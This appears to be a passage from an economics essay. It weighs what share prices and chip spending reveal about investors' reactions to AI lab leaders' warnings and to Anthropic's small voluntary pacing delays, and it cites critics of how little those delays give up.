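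Share prices on 14 September look most like the last row, with Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in place of the laboratories, since all three develop models and buy huge quantities of chips. Anthropic's defenders can point to the fall in chip shares, which counts against the idea that talk of danger raises the value of everything connected with AI. Its critics can point to the rise in the three buyers' shares, which suggests that a collective slowdown might suit established companies, as the theory of regulatory capture would predict.

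The two messages can also have offsetting effects on the valuation. Suppose investors think a laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of being worth $2 trillion and is otherwise worthless, so they value it at $1 trillion. A warning persuades them that its models are more capable than they had thought, and they raise the chance to 55 per cent and the valuation to $1.1 trillion. The same speech includes a promise that delays the payoff by a year. If investors require a 10 per cent annual return, the delay brings the valuation back to $1 trillion. An unchanged price would therefore not show that investors had ignored the speech.

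### A test with Anthropic's own shares

Anthropic had no listed shares on 14 September, so the falls that day are not direct evidence of whether its warnings raised its own value. The first chance to see that came on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay. In it he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI that improves AI.

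Anthropic also took two steps alone. It would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to improve later ones, and it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) led with the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh relays Reuters' report that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

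This is the opposite of what the second row of the table predicts. Investors may have thought that a model worth delaying must be very good, or that Anthropic was more likely to get a law that would also bind its rivals. They may also have noticed that Anthropic had given up little. The law Amodei proposed would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times as long as the one Anthropic adopted.

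Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the promise so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. He now thought the proposal was closer to 85. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level of ability, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

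Amodei called the wait an experiment and a first small step. Its defenders can say that no law required it and that six weeks matter to a company whose revenue grew by 45 per cent in a quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was instead frustrated that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The rise in the shares is weak evidence about any of this, because the cost of the delay was too small to show in the price. If everything Anthropic will ever earn arrived six weeks later, and investors wanted a 10 per cent annual return, the company would be worth about 1.1 per cent less, or roughly $1 on a share that had been trading at about $91.50. In the six trading days before the essay, the price had dropped from $97 to below $83 and climbed back above $90 with no announcement about pace, so an 8 per cent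 move was not unusual.

Economists deal with this problem by collecting many events, but even the thirty model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied gave fragile results. Amodei's call gives only two dates, and oil prices, interest rates and Altman's remark about OpenAI's listing also affected share prices on the first. Share price movements also reflect how investors' expectations changed that day, so a warning that everyone already expected would not move prices even if investors cared about it a great deal.

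Orders for chips and data centres are slower to change but easier to interpret. In late October, six weeks after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed that AI development should slow down, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were planning to spend more in 2026 than they had planned in January.
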